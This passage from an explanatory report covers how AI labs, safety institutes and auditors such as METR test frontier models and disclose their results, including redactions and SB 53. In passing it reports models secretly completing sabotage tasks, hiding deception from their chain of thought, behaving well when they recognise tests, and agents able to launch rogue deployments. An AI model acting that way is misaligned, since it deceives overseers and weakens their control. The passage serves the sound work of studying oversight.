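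This makes one of the most worrying results hard to interpret. On SHADE-Arena, the Claude models were much better than OpenAI's at secretly completing the harmful task. That test used each company's normal tool system but still didn't preserve hidden reasoning. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well the models could work in this setup. OpenAI's models may have seemed safer partly because the test made them less capable.

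OpenAI had a different problem with its tests of conflicting instructions. Its human testers had found the prompts by attacking specific OpenAI models, and the company then used the same prompts on Claude. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 100 of 1,000 possible prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester builds a test from the 100 prompts that the first model failed on, the second will fail on only about ten of them and will look ten times as robust.

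Anthropic designed some of its fictional scenarios around Claude's known faults, so these scenarios could similarly favour OpenAI's models. A fairer test would combine attacks developed against both companies' models.

Grading was imperfect too. In one jailbreak test, Claude's score matched o3's only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 as a judge and usually hid which model had produced each conversation. This prevents the judge from favouring a model by name, but it might still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

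Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed to have made a precise comparison. The exercise was more useful for finding weaknesses in the tests and unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI noted that Anthropic's scenarios covered subjects its own tests didn't prioritise, and called for more standard testing software. Before another round, each company could supply code that connects its models to the other's test harness, and both could try the tools on a few practice tasks to check that they work.

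Joint tests like these may remain rare. Anthropic expects them to be a small part of its testing because they take a lot of organisation and expertise in unfamiliar models. It considers releasing test materials openly more practical on a large scale. Access also depends on relations between the companies. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a repost of a Techzine article, reports that Anthropic revoked the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

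### Government institutes run the same test

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B to see whether they would get the same results. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their scores on two public tests. The second test uses an F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

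| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. The teams compared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning.

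After the correction, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%. More than 60% of the mistakes first attributed to the model had come from the way the institute ran the test. If two companies had published these error rates for their own models, most readers would have concluded that the model with the lower rate was better.

The reading scores differed instead because the US team let the model reason before answering and spent more time improving the instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. These were differences in elicitation, so there was no single correct score for all three teams to match.

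Nine members of the network took part in a later joint exercise that tested agents. It was published in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). For the cybersecurity part, British, European and Australian teams started from the same setup and changed one setting at a time. They tested two models on 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each.

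Altering the instructions or removing one of the tools made no significant difference in the main statistical analysis, though a higher temperature made one model perform worse. That model ran out of its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of tasks, but doubling the allowance barely improved the success rate.

Small differences had large effects in the 2024 exercise, unlike in this one. The results may have differed because the institutes used separate implementations in 2024, whereas the cybersecurity teams first agreed on a common baseline. This suggests that sharing working code prevents more disagreement than agreeing on a list of settings, although the two exercises also involved very different tasks.

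Graders were a larger source of disagreement in the other part of the exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Seah and colleagues compared two AI judges with human reviewers. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin.

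Some tasks were ambiguous even to human reviewers, who disagreed, for example, about whether an agent could safely send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A better AI judge cannot settle that question, so the teams recommend agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass for such tasks. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) later agreed on the main features of an agent before testing how it handled sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding.

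Developers could copy the 2024 design without revealing anything about their unreleased models. Each would run its own version of a test on the same open model, and they would then compare scores. If two companies' scores were six points apart, the companies would know their methods differed enough to matter and could look for the cause before comparing their own models.

### A metric offered to competitors

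Anthropic has also proposed a measure that other developers could adopt, the R&D Automation Index, which is the source of the 26% figure for work that Claude "leads". The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most for Anthropic's results: at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4, described as "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

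Anthropic used its own models to rate work described in internal records, including Slack messages. Less than 1% of the work was at AL4 in February 2026, and by August more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

Another developer would need more than the scale to reproduce this figure:

- the rules for dividing work into tasks and giving each task a weight
- the types of records to include, and how to treat work that staff discussed in person and never wrote down
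- the rating instructions, the model that applied them and examples near the boundary between AL3 and AL4
- human ratings for a sample of tasks, to estimate how often the model is wrong
- an outside check of the records and ratings

The error rate could matter a great deal. Suppose 20% of the work is really at AL4, and the rater misses a tenth of it but wrongly gives AL4 to a tenth of everything else. The measured share would be

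0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26

or 26%. With half as many errors of each kind, the same company would report 23%.

The February figure was under 1%. If the rater had wrongly put a tenth of lower-level work at AL4, it would have been about 10%, so an error rate that high is unlikely for that month, assuming Anthropic used the same method. But by August, more of the work may have been close to the boundary, where mistakes are easier to make.

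Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Developers could examine that risk by writing 200 fictional work records and having each company's model rate them. They would learn how much the models' ratings differ without sharing their real records.

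No other developer appears to have published a figure using the index. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI gave an update on automating its research earlier in September, but that update was separate from Anthropic's proposal. For now, the index can show a trend within one company if its method stays the same, but not which company has automated most.

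A company could also get a high score by automating many tasks that have little effect on progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining several measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers the company employs and how often AI systems subvert its controls. None of these is reliable alone, but agreement between several would make a claim about automation more convincing.

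### Competition law

Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals from making agreements that restrict competition. Rivals can also break the law by exchanging confidential commercial information, even if they never agree on a price, because knowing each other's plans can make them compete less. Test data can include such information. Scores for an unreleased model show how good a competitor's next product will be, and a testing schedule may reveal when it will launch.

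Sharing a grader's error rate or the code for a safety test carries much less legal risk, since neither reveals much about a company's prices or plans. The risk increases when companies also agree on what to do with the results. For example, if five developers adopt the same test and also promise not to release any model that scores above 70%, they have agreed to limit what they sell, not just how to measure something. They might have good safety reasons, but they would need legal advice and possibly explicit permission from the authorities.

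The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with competition law, but it does not describe them. Companies can reduce the risk of breaching that law by sharing only what the safety purpose requires, having a neutral organisation collect sensitive data, or publishing the method. The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise used only public models, and both companies published their findings, so it revealed less about future products than an exchange of unreleased results would have.

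### Trade secrets and free-riding

Sharing a detailed method can help a competitor, even when the law allows it. Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive measures, such as how companies divide their computing power, and perhaps publish only totals for the industry. This protects individual companies' figures, but the totals are meaningful only if all the companies use the same definitions.

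Free-riding is a separate problem. Suppose a good test costs $3 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of six companies. Together they would gain $6 million, but no single company would pay for the whole test, and each would prefer the others to pay. The AI Safety Fund partly solves this by pooling money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Companies that paid nothing may still benefit from the resulting tests, but for safety tests this is often desirable, because an accident at one company can hurt the public and damage trust in its competitors.

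The Forum can limit its confidential exchange to companies that sign the agreement, but a member that contributes little could still benefit from everyone else's discoveries. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading developers. It could require each participant to contribute something, but a strict rule might exclude small companies that have few discoveries to share, even though they have the most to learn.

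### When everyone uses the same test

A mistake in a shared test also affects everyone who uses it. In the joint cybersecurity exercise, the instructions for one public task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Any company that used the uncorrected task could have underestimated its model for the same reason, and agreement between the companies would have made the wrong result look more reliable.

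Suppose five developers each have a different test for the same dangerous behaviour, and each test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the developers all rely on one shared test, the chance is 20%. Real tests have some weaknesses in common, so using five would help less than this, but it could still help a lot.

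Developers can reduce this risk by using a common test for comparisons and keeping different private tests of their own to look for new problems. When a developer's private test finds a problem the common test missed, the developer can propose an addition to the next version of the common test.

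## What do outside auditors need to see, and what may they publish?

When developers exchange methods, they decide what to share, and the public can rarely check what they exchanged. An outside auditor can examine a developer's claims on the public's behalf, but only as far as the developer gives it access, and the public learns only what the auditor is allowed to publish.

### What each kind of access makes possible

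An auditor who can use the model can check its 62% score on the invented laboratory test by asking it new questions and seeing whether the score is similar. Access to the model won't show whether staff looked at the 25 final questions while they were still tuning the prompt. For that, the auditor needs the dated logs of every run, and probably a conversation with the people who did the tuning.

| Access to | What the auditor can check | What it still takes on trust |
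|---|---|---|
| The model | What it can do, and how it behaves in situations the auditor chooses | That the company uses or releases the same version |
| The model's full written reasoning | Whether it mentioned being tested or considered cheating | That training did not teach it to leave such thoughts out |
| Information about training and testing | Whether a low score could come from weak elicitation or from training that suppressed an ability | That the developer's answers are correct |
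| Logs, incident files and drafts | Whether staff left out runs, moved a threshold or softened a finding | That the records are complete |
| Staff | Whether employees agree with the company's written answers | That the people who speak are typical and feel free to be frank |

An auditor also needs enough time to use its access. In a few days, it can do little more than run tests it has already built. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It took about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With that much time, an auditor can follow up on a surprising answer, which is often how it learns something the developer had not thought to mention.

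### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranked by how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. AAL-2 and AAL-3 give auditors deeper access and rely less on the company's word. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

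For the laboratory test, an auditor near the bottom of the scale would read the logs the developer provided. An auditor at the top would need a way to collect logs that staff could not have edited and to detect runs that were never logged. Most companies would find this inconvenient, and much of the technology for it is still immature.

An assurance level describes the audit rather than the company, so readers need both the level and the finding. A developer could get a very bad result from an AAL-3 audit, or a reassuring one from an AAL-1 audit that a developer determined to deceive the auditors could also have passed.

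### What auditors keep from developers

Auditors may also need to keep some information from the developer. A developer could train its model on unreleased test questions, and staff who know which planted cases an auditor will use to test the company's monitoring can tune the monitor to catch them. An auditor may also want to keep its suspicions and its list of interviewees private until it has heard people's unprepared answers.

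The evaluation can then stall because the developer doesn't want to hand over its model and the evaluator doesn't want to send its questions to the developer's servers. Two existing computer security techniques could help.

The simpler one is a cryptographic commitment. The evaluator joins its file of questions to a long random string and runs both through a standard function that produces a short fingerprint:

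fingerprint = H(questions + random string)

An evaluator can let others check that it didn't swap its test questions after seeing the results. Before the test, it adds a random string to the file of questions and publishes the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. Changing a single letter in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the questions. The random string stops someone from guessing the contents and checking the guess. After the evaluator retires the questions, it publishes the file so anyone can confirm that the fingerprint matches. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the questions were any good. A developer can use the same method to show an auditor that the model it tested and the model it released are the same file.

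The second technique is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer and the evaluator first check a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program running in the enclave. Then the developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions. The program releases only the results they agreed on, such as a pass or fail for each question.

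Enclaves have had security flaws, and tests of agents are harder to run inside them because the agents need tools and often a network. A score alone doesn't explain a failure. In the 2025 exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI, staff found faults in the harness by studying what the models had written. If they had seen only the scores from an enclave, those faults would have looked like weaknesses in the models. So enclaves suit fixed sets of questions much better than open-ended investigations.

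### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025, on terms that have changed. The first review covered a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared with METR: an unredacted copy of the report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence behind a decision that the model had not crossed a danger threshold. METR also got permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

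METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that training had not quietly reduced a relevant ability. Others concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to stop writing about it but still deceive. This would make the chain of thought a poor guide to its intentions.

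Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone reading only the finished report would have had little reason to ask for those details.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and others privately. By publication it had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. That is weak evidence. If a share *s* of the relevant staff know about a problem and would mention it, the chance that *n* randomly chosen interviewees all fail to raise it is

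(1 − s)ⁿ

If *s* is 20%, one interview has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while 15 interviews have about a 3.5% chance. But volunteers are not a random sample, and people who distrust their employer may be especially likely or especially unlikely to come forward.

METR had no direct way to verify some of the information it received, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into one model than another.

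Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's report. METR considered their scope, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any redacted passage mattered to its disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions fairly small, clearly marked and, on balance, justified. When METR said readers needed to know how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models, Anthropic added a summary of the evidence it had withheld.

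METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems before publication, so the published list understates how much the review changed. One remaining recommendation was that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents.

### Reports that changed under review

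In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one 3 March. It published both reviews and recommends the first because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Publishing both helps readers see how the report changed. Someone who read only the later review would see a report that had already benefited from METR's criticism, and might credit Anthropic with more careful reasoning than it had shown at first.

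METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It worried mainly that the model might behave well because it recognised the tests. The company's assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested there could be more. METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could see without METR's special access.

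METR was harsher in its May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

Much of the problem was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to answer this kind of survey accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

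A hypothetical survey shows how much these faults could matter. Suppose 15 researchers are asked whether a model could replace them, and all 15 are recorded as saying no. The share of the wider staff who would say yes could still be as high as 18%, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)¹⁵ falls to 5%. If one of the 15 never answered and would have said yes, the upper limit rises to about 28%. The survey was too small to rule out much even without the miscount.

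METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a confidential supplement from Anthropic that contained the survey questions, details of the follow-up with participants and some results of internal monitoring. A member of the public who saw only "none of our staff said yes" could not have identified most of the faults without seeing the questions' wording and answer options.

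Even so, METR agreed with the report's conclusion. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The summary "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is therefore true but misleading, because it omits that METR found the company's argument inadequate.

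### Four companies in one exercise

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the full chain of thought, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved what confidential information could appear in a joint public report, but had no right to approve the report itself.

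METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR assessed whole companies over a set period, so it could cover models that were not yet public. Companies publish a system card only when they release a model, and by then they may have been using it for months.

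METR was unusually frank about the concessions it made. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until that company approved the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR said it made some of these choices because it needed good working relationships with the developers.

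The last concession makes the exercise less useful for comparing methods. METR had seen the monitoring arrangements of four competitors and was probably better placed than any other outsider to rank them. Its readers learn about the industry as a whole, but not which company has the weakest safeguards.

### From an investigation to a redacted assessment

METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face required a different kind of access, because it studied the actions, written reasoning and messages of OpenAI's agents, none of which Hugging Face could have seen in full. METR described its method in an appendix but, as *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) acknowledges, did not publish its prompts or code. The prompts matter if an AI model helped to sort the agents' messages, because slightly different instructions could change how many agents were counted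 as willing participants. Another team with the same records could follow METR's general approach but might not get the same counts.

In October, METR published a much lighter review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

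In the November assessment, by contrast, METR had 11 weeks of deep access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It considered this figure very uncertain, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

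Readers can assess the benchmark-based part of the estimate better than the rest, because the reported figures show how much it depends on the method. Infobae reports 1.9 times for this part, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had put it at 1.7, and METR got a higher number because it could include unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

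The 80% figure is much harder to assess. On a simple reading, if the overall rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. If AI caused only half the increase, the figure would be 1.5. These cases imply very different things about how fast progress could become, and readers have little published evidence for choosing between them. The unpublished evidence might not settle the question either. METR explains that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained unsure about them.

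Private access still let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

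### How to read a redaction statement

METR now opens its reviews with a short redaction statement. The statements in the November reviews cover what the developer had the right to remove, whether it removed anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. For the acceleration assessment, METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

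| Review | Developer's control over METR's text | What METR disclosed | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage pilot, October 2025 | Publication review, by informal understanding only for confidential information | Anthropic made no changes | The text gives METR's own view, but some of its evidence is private |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Could redact their own information or withdraw; could not block the report | No further important redactions, except where noted | METR's conclusions don't rest on other hidden evidence, though some supporting detail is gone |
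| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Anthropic used neither | Nothing is missing, but METR saw only one document |
| Acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence | METR's conclusion is known; most of its reasoning can't be checked |

A heavily redacted review can rest on far better evidence than one with no redactions. The October review has no redactions because METR had seen very little that it could not have published. Judging the two reviews by their number of redactions would wrongly rank the October review higher.

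Redaction statements depend on the evaluator's judgement about which omissions matter. Someone reading the four-company report to learn about one company's monitoring, for example, might have found some of the details METR left out very important.

A veto creates another problem, because readers see only the reviews that the developer let through. Suppose 40% of an evaluator's reviews are unfavourable, and a developer blocks half of those and none of the others. The published share of unfavourable reviews would be

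0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 25%

There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and METR's critical review of May 2026 was published. An evaluator can remove the doubt by announcing each review when it starts, so that people notice if one never appears. This doesn't work if companies can withdraw without public notice, as they could in the four-company exercise.

### Should the evidence itself be public?

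Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the debate about auditors has started in the wrong place. An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false. She thinks companies' claims about whether they might lose control of their AI systems are mostly too vague for that, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring the risk, so an AI auditor can't apply established rules as a financial auditor can, and has to make difficult scientific judgements that other experts might reject.

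Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would then have to trust METR's honesty but not its judgement. She expects three benefits. Competitors could copy safety practices, which they rarely learn about in enough detail now. Scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate about standards. And outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

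Brookings makes the related argument that having access is not the same as having evidence. For example, METR received computing-power estimates in 2025 that it couldn't confirm. Even if an evaluator lists 20 kinds of access, readers still need to know what it examined, what it found and which findings it could confirm.

Developers answer that publishing the evidence would be dangerous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's November assessment harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, worsening the risks that concern METR. He said the company is still assessing this trade-off.

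McCandlish's argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because here the same information can be both a trade secret and dangerous to publish. The first benefit Cotra describes also depends on competitors reading public reports closely and copying what works. If they copy safety practices, they will copy training methods too. But Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public later that month, so it would have had commercial reasons to withhold the same passages even if they had posed no danger, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

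The two positions conflict less over some kinds of evidence than others. Details of how well a monitor catches planted misbehaviour, how staff counted incidents or how they worded a survey would help competitors make their systems safer but would hardly speed up their research. Competitors probably would work faster if they learned which research tasks AI has taken over and what made that possible. A developer therefore has a reasonable case for redacting information about automated research, but needs to explain why it redacts details of its monitoring, incident counts or surveys.

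When evidence has to stay private, a second evaluator could examine it without seeing the first one's conclusions. Suppose METR attributes 80% of an acceleration to AI and another team attributes 40% to it from the same files. Readers would learn, without seeing the files, that the answer depends heavily on who is judging. Agreement would be reassuring, though less so if both teams had similar backgrounds and had talked to the same employees. A second review would be expensive, and more people would know the secrets, but it would address Cotra's concern about private judgement more directly than a longer list of redactions would.

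### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

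METR has the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- In the second tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute.
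- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second.

The terms came out of a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

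For someone reading a review, the difference between the first and second tiers matters most. If a first-tier evaluator publishes nothing, it may have found nothing, run out of time or failed to get approval. In the second and third tiers, the company can shorten a report but can't prevent its publication.

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain staff, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

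| Evaluator | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
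| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

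The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also weakens interviews as a check on the company, because the most valuable thing an employee can tell an auditor is something the company would not confirm. Apollo would then need a document or log to support the employee's statement, and might find one if it had access to the relevant systems. Without that access, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified statement.

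### Who pays, and who chooses

An auditor that depends on a developer has a reason to be lenient. Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. METR published its own proposals in October 2026, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

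METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *Featured Research* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which are credits for running their models. METR could buy the tokens if it had to, but it could not replace the access, so it depends on the few companies that have the advanced models it exists to study. It acknowledged this dependence when it described how the need for good relationships had shaped the four-company exercise. Hardly any evaluator with deep access would meet a strict reading of Anthropic's condition on operational dependence.

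Goodfire is a commercial example of the problem. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it is independent. But Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks more like contract work than an audit. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, so its work may be very useful to OpenAI without giving the public much assurance.

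Experts told Reuters they were also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. A company could pick the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, or decline to renew its agreement with a strict one. It could reduce this suspicion by agreeing to a fixed term in advance and promising to publish its reasons if it ended the agreement early. Having several evaluators would also help if they covered the same subjects, because an unusually lenient one would stand out, but OpenAI's four evaluators each cover a different subject.

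Auditors also rely on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz, the company said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. The three researchers have criticised the terms of the November agreements, which they think make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One recalled that auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during the researcher's last week at the company, although Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

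These accounts don't settle whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A company has to be able to punish someone who leaks secrets that an audit doesn't need. But other employees will have the dismissals in mind when auditors interview them, and those who aren't sure what is allowed will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving staff written permission to discuss specified subjects with the auditors, and by showing the auditors that document. The auditors would then know whether an employee who declined to answer was following a rule or being cautious.

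## What does the law require, and who could maintain a common standard?

Outside evaluators currently get whatever access they can negotiate with each developer. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. These laws mainly require developers to publish policies and summaries of results, and none requires them to publish the method behind a test. The European Union requires developers to document their evaluation methods, but only regulators have a right to see the documents.

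### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' guide, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

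A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and uses outside assessors. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from control.

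SB 53 requires summaries but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. It doesn't mention model settings, harnesses, graders or the number of attempts. While the bill was before the legislature, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The short statement that the model scored 62% on the invented laboratory test, against an expert baseline of 70%, would probably count as a summary.

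The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If staff knew that the grader's errors had lowered the score from 69% to 62% and published only the lower figure, California's attorney general could argue that the report was misleading. If nobody had checked the grader, the developer would have a better defence. The ban therefore discourages a developer from hiding problems it knows about, but gives staff little reason to look for others.

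SB 53 is stricter about redactions. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the original for five years. These requirements apply only to redactions, so a developer that never included the number of attempts in its summary doesn't have to explain the omission.

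The rule on changes has a similar gap. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't have to list the differences or keep the old version online. If it changes only how it runs a test, for example by cutting the attempts per question from ten to one, the rule may not apply.

### A promise that becomes enforceable

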